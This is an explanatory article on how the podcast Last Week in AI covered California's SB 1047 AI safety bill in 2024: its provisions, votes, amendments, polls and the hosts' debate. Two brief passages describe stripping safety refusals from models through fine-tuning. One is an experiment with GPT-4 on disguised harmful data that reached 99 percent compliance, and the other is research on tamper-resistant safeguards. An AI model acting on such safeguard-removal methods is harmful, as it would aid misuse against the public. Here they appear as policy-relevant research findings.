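# How the podcast Last Week in AI covered California's SB 1047 in 2024

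## What was SB 1047, and which episodes covered it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety requirements on companies training the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *Last Week in AI*, a weekly news podcast hosted by Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris, reported on the bill from that summer into the autumn.

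Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped write the bill, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener took up the subject after talking with people in San Francisco who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Wiener published a statement of intent and then looked for organisations to help turn it into legislation. Calvin's employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, helped, as did Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Calvin said the bill gave legal force to AI companies' existing voluntary promises, mostly about security and testing for serious risks. Calvin was an advocate for the bill, and his description slightly understates it, since the bill's final text also required yearly outside audits.

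The bill drew far more attention than state bills usually do. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Google and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

### Which models and which harms

The legislature amended the bill ten times. The description below uses the text that went to the governor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

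The duties applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, while the $100 million threshold would have been adjusted only for inflation. According to 80,000 Hours, no model that existed in August 2024 was large enough to be covered.

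A company could also become a developer under the bill by further training (fine-tuning) someone else's covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the company that had trained the original model remained responsible for the altered one. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, because their developers would have had to consider in advance what strangers might do with them.

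The harms in question were very large ones. The bill's term was "critical harm", and it took in:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
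- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from software that included a covered model, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm.

### What developers had to do

Most of the developer's obligations applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its precautions, how it would test for the risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to name senior staff responsible for compliance and publish a copy of the protocol, redacting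 it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a provision many people misread. It covered only the training run and the copies of the model that the developer controlled, so open-weight developers had no duty to shut down copies other people had downloaded, which would have been impossible anyway. The rest of the bill still applied to them. Their testing procedures had to consider what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model or removed its safeguards, and that test is much harder to pass for a model with public weights.

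Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

After a model's release, the company's duties would mostly have involved reporting. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement for the state's Attorney General and the company to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. It would also have barred companies from retaliating against employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

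Beyond its rules for developers, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect identifying information from customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations, and it included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, subject to funding.

### Who could sue, and for what

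The Attorney General could enforce the bill by bringing a civil case. The bill gave members of the public no new right to sue over an unsafe model, but it left their existing rights under other laws unchanged. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction.

For the most serious violations, a court could impose a civil penalty on a developer of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. On a $100 million training run, that comes to $10 million and then $30 million. The bill set no cap on damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could also seek.

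Under the text of SB 1047, a developer could face a penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty clause did not require $500 million of damage. 80,000 Hours described a higher bar, telling its listeners that a developer could face liability and a fine if it broke the rules and its model caused critical harm.

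The imminent-threat condition relates to one of the main disputes over the bill. Under *pre-harm enforcement*, the state penalises a developer for skipping required precautions before any harm occurs. Under *outcome-based deterrence*, developers largely choose their own precautions and face liability if a catastrophe follows. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had asked legislators to greatly narrow pre-harm enforcement. The final text was between the two approaches. The Attorney General could seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but could ask a court to order compliance after any violation.

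To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive. "Reasonable care" is a standard phrase from negligence law, and Calvin argued that companies already owed a duty of this kind.

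### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists every action and vote. The main ones, all in 2024, were these:

- **7 February:** Wiener introduced the bill in the Senate.
- **2 April:** The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it, 9 to 0.
- **21 May:** The full Senate passed it, 32 to 1.
- **2 July:** The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it, 9 to 1.
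- **15 August:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it with amendments, 11 to 3.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passed it, 48 to 16.
- **29 August:** The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9.
- **9 September:** The bill went to the governor.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoed it.

Opposition in the Senate grew from one no vote in May to nine in August, even though the amendments in between had mostly softened the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators dropped, among other things, a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

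The bill's basic design changed less. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing, already described safeguards for powerful models, duties for suppliers of computing power, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. Newsom vetoed the bill one day before the deadline for acting on the year's bills. IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* (2024) quoted his objection that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

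### The podcast and its hosts

*Last Week in AI* goes through the week's AI news story by story. A typical episode in 2024 ran about two hours and began with new products and business news. Policy came late, in a segment called "Policy & Safety", so SB 1047 usually came up more than an hour into the episode.

In the introduction to Last Week in AI's *#184* (2024), Kurenkov mentioned finishing a PhD in AI at Stanford the year before and working at a generative AI startup. The startup was apparently Astrocade, since the notes for several episodes that summer invited listeners to try "Andrey's generative AI application" on its site. According to episode #171, Astrocade had raised $12 million, about an eighth of what it would have cost to train a single covered model, so the bill would have been very unlikely to affect a company of its size.

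Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security. In March 2024 Gladstone had published an action plan, commissioned by the US State Department, that called for a new federal AI agency and for licences to train models above set levels of computing power. These proposals went well beyond SB 1047. Calvin named licensing as one of the stronger measures that some people in AI safety wanted but the bill left out. Harris's sympathy for the bill is therefore unsurprising, and listeners had reason to weigh it with Gladstone's proposals in mind.

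### The episodes

Seven episodes between #170 and #185 carried eight stories about SB 1047. The dates and times below come from the show's notes, mainly the archive of Last Week in AI (2024). The lengths are approximate because they are the gaps between one story's timestamp and the next. Kurenkov hosted every episode in the table.

| Episode | Released (2024) | Co-host | SB 1047 story | Starts at | Length |
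|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #172 | Before 25 July | Harris | Y Combinator rallies startups against the bill | 1:23:02 | 5 min |
| #178 | 16 August | Harris | Fei-Fei Li, the "Godmother of AI", criticises the bill | 1:39:35 | 10 min |
| #180 | 2 September | Harris | Legislators weaken the bill before the final vote | 1:38:20 | 10 min |
| #181 | 14 September | Harris | A poll finds Californians in favour | 1:56:27 | 5 min |
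| #181 | 14 September | Harris | Elon Musk supports the bill | 2:01:31 | 2 min |
| #182 | 17 September | Harris | The legislature approves the bill | 1:08:16 | 3 min |
| #183 | 26 September | Harris | Employees urge Newsom to sign | 1:39:50 | 3 min |
| #185 | 11 October | Gavin Purcell | Newsom vetoes the bill | 1:13:08 | 5 min |

The coverage totals about 43 minutes. Li's criticism and the August amendments took up nearly half of that, while the bill's passage got about three minutes. Harris was absent when the show covered the veto. Kurenkov said in #184 that Harris had a new baby and would be away for the foreseeable future, and Purcell, of the podcast *AI for Humans*, filled in on #185.

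The notes for #179 list no story about the bill, although that episode came out on 20 August, five days after the Appropriations Committee vote. The notes for #184 don't list one either, although it came out on 2 October, three days after the veto. The most likely explanation is that Kurenkov and the guest host Jon Krohn recorded it before Newsom vetoed the bill. Last Week in AI's *#184* (2024) does list other AI bills that Newsom had signed, on election deepfakes and performers' digital likenesses, in its policy segment.

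Gaps like this were common because Kurenkov edited the show alone while working full time. In #184 he called the editing "a major bottleneck" and talked about hiring someone. The notes to #176 included an apology for a delay of about a week, and those to Last Week in AI's *#183* (2024) included another apology. The hosts recorded #182 around 6 or 7 September, shortly before the bill reached the governor, but released it about a week and a half later, on 17 September, almost three weeks after the Assembly vote. The story in #180 about changes "before final vote" came out five days after that vote. The 16 August date for #178 is also late, because it is the date of a second upload with repaired audio.

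The hosts' predictions should therefore be judged by the date they recorded the episode, not the date they released it. A forecast that looks outdated on the day of release may have been reasonable when they made it.

The podcast app Metacast lists #184 as episode 223, so it is safer to use the number in the show's own title. Metacast's transcript of that episode also misspells Jon Krohn as "John Crone", a typical error in these machine-made transcripts.

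## What did the hosts argue about the bill and its critics?

The hosts argued about SB 1047 longest in #178, where they spent nearly ten minutes on an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Kurenkov introduced the story by saying that the show was "again covering responses" to the bill, probably referring to *#172* (2024), released on 1 July. According to the show's notes, that episode had a story about Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, rallying companies against the bill.

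That is the earliest confirmed story about the bill. In February, episode #156 had spent about a minute on the 50 AI bills that US states were introducing each week, but its notes don't name SB 1047. The notes and transcripts for #165, #168, #170, #174, #176 and #177 have no story about the bill.

In Last Week in AI's *#178* (2024), Harris mentioned that OpenAI had published its safety report on GPT-4o that morning or the day before, so the hosts must have recorded around 8 August, two days after Li's article came out. The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill a week after the recording, so the hosts were discussing the July version, which was stricter in several ways than the text that reached the governor.

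### Li's objections

Li (2024), in the *Fortune* article *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill…*, objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse, along with the person who misused it. She argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so developers would become defensive and innovation would suffer.

Li also attacked the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model they feared someone could delete, and that this would devastate open-source development. She said universities would suffer too, because their students learn by studying open-weight models and already have far less data and computing power than large companies. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary. Academic models were too small to reach it, but she argued that the bill would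 cover universities if governments paid for them to train bigger ones. She was most alarmed that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She said she supported AI legislation in general and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

Pelosi and the members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto the bill cited the article prominently, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.

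Li overstated the liability rule. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus replied that developers would not have to predict every use, only put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of catastrophes, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. Li's worry was more justified in July than it would have been later. The bill then required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to legislators that month, and this is harder to promise than reasonable care.

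Li's claim about the kill switch was weaker. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Wiener cited amendments of this kind as a response to the open-source community. Lovely called Li's claim false, but neither host raised this objection. Kurenkov repeated the claim in his summary of the article, and Harris went straight to what Li had left out.

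### Harris's reply

Harris began by pointing out that famous researchers supported the bill too, including Bengio and Hinton. He saw the usual split between people who take existential risk seriously and people who don't.

Harris's main complaint was that Li discussed the bill's drawbacks without addressing its purpose, which was to prevent catastrophes. He accepted that its effects on academia were a valid and important concern, but thought they had to be weighed against the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. If Li thought those catastrophes were implausible, he wanted her to argue that.

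Harris was right that Li's article ignores the bill's benefits, and the omission is worse than he said. Li never mentions weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties. She accuses the bill of failing to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", but the harms she then names are bias and deepfakes, which it was never meant to address. Her omission doesn't remove the bill's drawbacks, though, and Harris answered only one of them in any detail, the burden on small developers, by citing the $100 million threshold.

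He also said that catastrophe was not guaranteed, but that governments don't respond to uncertainty about nuclear war and chemical weapons by doing nothing. This shows that some precautions can be reasonable before the evidence is complete, but not that SB 1047 contained the right ones. A later analysis for the California Assembly quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, which states that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly jump. Harris focused on the danger of waiting, although he said that there were interesting arguments for and against the risk of catastrophe, and that the show had once spent a whole episode on them.

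Harris told listeners, "this is my own bias showing, of course", and said he had done a lot of work in the area. He didn't add that Gladstone's proposals went further than the bill.

He also complained that the bill contained a lot of "pork", meaning provisions added to get everybody on board, and gave workplace displacement as an example. He thought these provisions made it easier for critics like Li to avoid the central argument.

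Harris had a point that the bill was cluttered, but his example of workers losing their jobs to AI was wrong. In its letter, Anthropic identified several provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes: rules on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, some labour-law provisions, and a requirement that cloud companies collect data on their customers. It blamed provisions outside the bill's "safety core" for much of the opposition to the bill. But neither the provisions it named nor the duties in the final bill dealt with job losses from AI. Harris may have been thinking of the rules protecting whistleblowers.

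Harris's mention of licensing was also misleading. He named it, along with computing thresholds and kill switches, as the sort of approach that Bengio and Hinton would favour. The bill included a computing threshold and a shutdown requirement, but it did not require a licence. The closest requirement in the July version, as Fortune (2024) described it, was that developers submit a certificate of compliance to a new state division. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers would have to create governance programmes before training began. A company would have had to prepare and file documents, but not wait for the state's permission to train or release a model. Harris may have been describing a family of policies rather than this bill, but a listener could easily have concluded that California was about to license AI models.

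### Whom the $100 million threshold protected

Harris argued that anyone who can spend $100 million to train a model can afford to comply with the bill. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would directly burden small companies and universities. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. Harris's argument also answers her hypothetical about better-funded universities, since a university with $100 million to spend on one training run could presumably pay for a safety plan and an audit.

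This answer is weaker for people who build on someone else's large model. Suppose Meta spends $300 million on computing power to train an open-weight model, and a startup with five employees then spends $50,000 adapting it to summarise medical records. Under the final text, the startup has no duties as a developer because it is far below the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and Meta remains responsible for the adapted model. The risk for the startup, and for a university that relies on published weights, is that this responsibility leads Meta not to publish its next model.

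This is the best version of Li's open-source objection, and the threshold doesn't resolve it. It's hard to say how often companies would have held models back, but the situation was plausible. In #177, guest host Jon Krohn guessed that Meta had spent more than $100 million on Llama 3.1, the large open-weight model it had just released.

In July, even the startup's own legal position was less clear than it later became. Anthropic asked legislators for a "more objective and predictable threshold" for fine-tuning, and suggested $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Companies that adapted large models therefore still had some reason to worry about whether the bill would cover them when Harris treated the $100 million figure as settling the question.

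### Kurenkov's position

Kurenkov thought the bill was probably fairly reasonable. He wanted some accountability, but holding the original developer responsible for what other people do with a model seemed a little unreasonable to him. He preferred the approach of the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk categories, and said open source was much trickier to regulate. In the previous episode, he had recalled that the EU law might at one point have made open-source developers liable, and said he believed legislators had since dropped the idea.

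Many people share his doubt about liability. Calvin argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this doubt comes from a misunderstanding of existing law. Some statutes do protect technology companies, such as Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Calvin said companies wrongly generalise from these statutes and assume nobody can sue them over software, when ordinary law has no exemption for harm caused by a computer.

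Anthropic, which might have had to pay, gave a better answer in its letter. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court won't blame the manufacturer, because it has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

That argument works less well for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. In #174, a month earlier, the hosts had discussed an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmful material disguised in a code. The altered model then complied with harmful instructions 99 percent of the time. OpenAI can at least try to detect such fine-tuning because it happens on the company's own systems, but the developer of a downloaded model can't. Kurenkov's argument was therefore stronger for open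 source than for liability in general. An open-weight developer does control whether to publish the model, which is why the bill emphasized assessment before release.

### Did industry ties explain who opposed the bill?

Harris attributed the split among well-known researchers to their beliefs about risk, while Kurenkov pointed to their employers. Kurenkov said Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and, to some extent, Li were on the industry side, and added, "Wow, big companies oppose regulation. Who would have thought?" He said Bengio and Hinton had no direct company affiliation, and he thought it mattered that they were outside Silicon Valley.

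The explanation fits LeCun best. He led AI research at Meta, which had a strong interest in open-weight models, and Kurenkov had reported earlier in the episode that LeCun was becoming a technical adviser to the chip startup Groq.

Ng's opposition is harder to attribute to business interests. He was known by then for teaching AI and investing in startups, and did not run a large AI lab. In June he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2024), that everyone benefits when anyone can do basic AI research and share the results, and he criticised the bill for its "hazardous capability" designation. He also told Fortune that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation, but that the bill wasn't one of them. He may have had business reasons for his view, but people without such reasons made the same argument.

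Fortune (2024) described Li as a former Google researcher, but that proves little, because Hinton had also worked at Google. Kurenkov missed a more relevant connection. According to Lovely, Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, and Fortune did not disclose this with her article. Readers should have been told, although the connection doesn't show that the investment determined her opinion.

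Companies were more divided than Kurenkov's joke implied. Anthropic, which expected to train models covered by the bill, was willing to support an amended version. Fortune's list of supporters included AI startups and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

Later in the segment, Kurenkov added that the bill's critics tended to dismiss catastrophic risk, which brought him close to Harris's view. Beliefs about risk probably explain people's positions on the bill better than their jobs do. Bengio, for example, defended the bill in Fortune (2024) a week after the recording as a "positive and reasonable step" towards both safety and innovation. But beliefs and jobs are hard to separate, since people who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to work for a company that builds it.

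### The dispute over Anthropic's letter

Harris also disagreed with Anthropic, which shared most of his fears. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic capabilities were likely in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all its proposed changes.

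The most important change was from enforcement before harm occurs to deterrence based on outcomes. The July bill would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over inadequate precautions, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were adequate. Its own safety policy was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months writing it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. An agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

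Anthropic proposed that every company that spends more than $100 million training a model should publish a safety plan, with the company deciding what goes in it. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Harris thought this came too late. He argued that if a company like Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, waiting for that to happen before holding anyone accountable could cost millions of lives. He granted that developers needed some latitude and "a bit of a safe harbor" to continue their work. But he said many people who usually agreed with Anthropic, including some of its own researchers, had told him they opposed its position. Listeners had no way to check those conversations, though some similar criticism was public. A commenter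 in the forum thread *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* singled out the letter's passage on deterrence as particularly concerning.

Harris was wrong to suggest that Anthropic's proposal would leave companies with no process they were liable for upholding. Anthropic's detailed list of amendments kept three grounds for action before any harm: failing to develop, publish or implement a safety plan; making materially false statements about it; and creating an imminent catastrophic risk. The shorter summary in the letter mentioned only honesty and transparency, which may explain the mistake.

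An invented case illustrates the remaining difference. A company spends $200 million training a model. Its safety plan contains a single weak test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks. A year after release, criminals use the model to shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage.

| Situation | July version of the bill | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack: the company follows its weak plan | The state can sue over the inadequate test | The state can't act unless there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
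| Before the attack: the company skips the test it promised | The state can sue | The state can sue |
| After the attack | The state can sue over the violation and the damage | The company shares liability if the plan fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to the attack |

Harris's objection holds for a company that honestly follows a weak plan. Anthropic presented the freedom to do this as an advantage, writing that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But in the example, most of the danger is to people who depend on the power grid. Deterrence also has a limit that neither Anthropic's letter nor the hosts discussed. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability adds the least deterrence for the largest disasters, the ones Harris had in mind.

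Anthropic's concern about the July bill was also serious. If the state had required a particular test that turned out to be useless, the company would have spent its time on compliance without making the grid any safer. Harris acknowledged the need for flexibility but didn't say how he would have provided it.

The August amendments moved the bill towards Anthropic's position. Anthropic (2024) then described the state's remaining power to enforce the bill before harm occurred as "substantially narrower", though still open to overreach. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a later California bill, SB 53, which fines large developers that break the commitments in their published safety frameworks. That gives the state a way to act before a disaster, as Harris wanted. But developers still write their own commitments, so a company with a weak plan faces less risk of a fine than one that breaks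 a strong plan.

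## How did the show follow the amendments and the bill's passage?

By the time Kurenkov and Harris returned to SB 1047 in episode #180, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had rewritten the part of the bill that Harris and Anthropic disagreed about. FastDemocracy's record shows that the committee put the bill on its "suspense file" on 7 August. California's appropriations committees use this file to hold bills that would cost the state money, and many never leave it. On 15 August the committee released SB 1047 with amendments, which were added to the text four days later.

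Last Week in AI's *#180* (2024) has a segment on the amendments, based on a TechCrunch story whose headline was that California "weakens bill to prevent AI disasters" after taking advice from Anthropic. The episode highlights list an analysis of the bill, but the notes don't record what either host concluded, or whether they agreed that the amendments weakened it.

### What changed in August

The largest change was to enforcement. Anthropic had asked legislators to narrow the state's power to penalise developers before any harm occurred, and they largely did. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The state could still ask a court to stop a dangerous operation, or sue if a model caused a catastrophe.

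That summary overstates the change, because the state could still seek fines over an imminent risk. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, gives examples of what a court could order before any harm occurred. It could tell a company to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued distributing a model commercially. If a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, and this caused no harm or imminent risk, it risked a fine under the July version of the bill and a court order to run the test after the August amendments.

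The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state body that would have received developers' certificates of compliance. AIPI's *Poll*, an August press release from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, lists ending the division among the changes that AI companies and some policymakers wanted, and mainly cites Anthropic's proposals. The amended bill kept some oversight. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would have issued guidance and standards, supervised by the Board of Frontier Models. The board was in the bill before August, since the California Assembly's analysis for a June hearing mentions plans to define its structure in more detail.

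The third change concerned the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which could have made a false certificate a crime. Bustamante, in the European legal bulletin IRIS, reported that Wiener removed both this penalty and the division in response to industry advice. According to the Future of Life Institute, the bill then contained no criminal violations, and only some of the civil ones carried penalties. Perjury means stating something you know to be false, so the old clause was never much of a threat to a developer who made an honest mistake in a safety test, though it did give executives a strong personal reason not to lie.

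Two smaller changes answered complaints about vagueness: "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", and developers who fine-tuned someone else's model got the $10 million threshold.

### Did California weaken the bill on Anthropic's advice?

TechCrunch's headline was mostly accurate, though both halves need some qualification. The state lost a specialised regulator and a way to punish careless companies early. The article's text was milder and described legislators as having "bent slightly" to pressure.

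In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill, credited Anthropic with many of the last amendments. He thought a few of them were big compromises that somewhat weakened the bill's protections, but he considered many of the bill's other changes plain improvements. The bill's backers avoided the word "weaken". Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presented the changes as coming from conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener, quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". Both men needed votes in the Assembly two weeks later, so they had no reason to draw attention to what the bill had lost.

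Anthropic's role is also a little less clear than the headline implies. By June, about a month before Anthropic sent its letter, Wiener had already committed to working on amendments to enforcement and whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly's analysis that month. Anthropic probably still shaped the final enforcement amendment.

Anthropic's response to the amendments also suggested that it had not got everything it wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stopped short of full support, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. OpenAI came out against the bill in the week after the committee vote, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level, as Fortune (2024) reported.

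### The poll in #181

Last Week in AI's *#181* (2024) has two SB 1047 stories back to back, and again the notes give only headlines and timings. The first story is about a poll in which, according to the headline, 7 in 10 Californians supported the bill and would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed it.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran the poll in late August. AIPI says in its press releases that its mission is to show that the public wants action on AI and to pressure lawmakers into taking it, so the poll's wording deserves a close look. AIPI told respondents that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Given the options "support", "oppose" and "not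 sure", about 70 percent chose support, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

The description is accurate but leaves out any drawbacks, and it's hard to imagine many people objecting to appropriate precautions against a catastrophe. Other polls from the same summer give some idea of how much the wording mattered.

| Poll (2024) | Commissioned by | What respondents heard | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
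| July | AIPI | The bill's aims, then arguments from both sides | 59% |
| Late August, covered in #181 | AIPI | The bill's aims only | 70% |
| August | California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving | 28% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | The bill's requirements, then arguments from both sides | 62% |

The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its poll question was much worse than AIPI's. The Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The bill's cost thresholds would have exempted almost all small startups from the developer rules.

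The September poll is the most useful of the four. After complaints about the earlier polls, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters online. Their main question described the bill's requirements, opponents' fear that it would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power, and supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent supported the bill, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. A poll by USC, a university with no obvious stake in the outcome, also found that voters supported the bill.

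So "most Californians" would have been a safe headline in #181, but "7 in 10" was on the high side. It's also doubtful that people held these opinions firmly. In the July poll, AIPI (2024) described the bill and the arguments about it, then asked whether respondents' own state legislators should vote for it. Only 47 percent said yes, while 15 percent said no and 38 percent weren't sure. Slightly more, 52 percent, wanted Newsom to sign it.

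Poll answers on who should regulate AI depended heavily on the question. Bold Decision (2024), a polling firm that interviewed 1,005 likely voters in August, found that 51 percent thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. AIPI and Ball asked instead whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47 percent said it should, while 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Both results could easily be right, since people may prefer a national law but still want a state law when there is no national one.

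The claim about blame is the weakest part of the headline. To get that answer, a pollster has to mention a veto and a later catastrophe together, which suggests the connection to respondents. Their answers are poor evidence of whom voters would actually blame years afterwards.

In early August, before the committee made the amendments discussed in #180, AIPI also asked 1,000 voters about Anthropic's proposals. Only 17 percent agreed that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm. Voters favored keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56 percent to 16. Legislators then narrowed enforcement before harm and abolished the division, but support for the bill in AIPI's next poll was, if anything, higher. I would not read much into the rise, since the wording differed, but it is consistent with a public that liked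 the idea of AI safety rules and wasn't following the details.

### Musk's endorsement

The second story in #181 was about Elon Musk's support for the bill, which Fortune called unexpected. On 26 August he posted that it was "a tough call" but that, all things considered, California "should probably pass" the bill, according to the text in NDTV (2024). He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. The headline in the notes, from Reuters' *Elon Musk voices support for California bill requiring safety tests on AI models* (2024), is firmer than his post.

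Musk's post endorsing the bill doesn't fit Kurenkov's joke in #178 about big companies opposing regulation. Musk ran xAI, whose later models the bill would probably have covered, so he was endorsing rules for his own company as well as for OpenAI, a competitor that had just opposed them.

Famous names may not have helped the bill much with voters. When AIPI and Ball listed prominent people and groups on each side, with Musk among the supporters and Pelosi among the critics, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics, a much narrower lead than the bill had in their main question.

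### Passage and the forecasts in #182

Last Week in AI's *#182* (2024) covered the legislature's approval of the bill. Kurenkov said the hosts had "kind of known that this was going to happen". The Assembly vote was closer than that suggests. The bill got 48 votes in the 80-member chamber, seven more than the 41 it needed, and ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* described it as having "squeaked by".

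Harris complained of inflated rhetoric "in all directions", including claims that the bill did things it didn't do, and called this a recurring problem. He gave no examples, but they include the Chamber of Commerce's poll question and Li's account of the kill switch. The California Assembly's analysts had complained in June that the bill had generated a lot of "misconception". Harris had added slightly to that misconception himself in #178, with his remarks about licensing and workplace displacement.

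The episode's next story, a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models, was relevant to the bill, although neither host made the connection. Such safeguards are meant to stop users from removing them through further training. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned their own model to remove the safeguards and trained it to resist that attack, while trying to preserve its useful abilities.

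Harris thought the method was better than earlier ones but not as good as the paper implied. It didn't protect against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, and it did badly against fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's parameters. He added that a developer can't take back a published model when someone invents a new attack. Since the bill's testing rules covered this kind of tampering, such a method might have helped a developer such as Meta show that it had taken reasonable care, but it would not have settled whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

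Kurenkov began by saying that Newsom would probably sign the bill, because it was "kind of a democratic effort" and Newsom was a Democrat. He also noted that the governor had taken no position and could still veto it.

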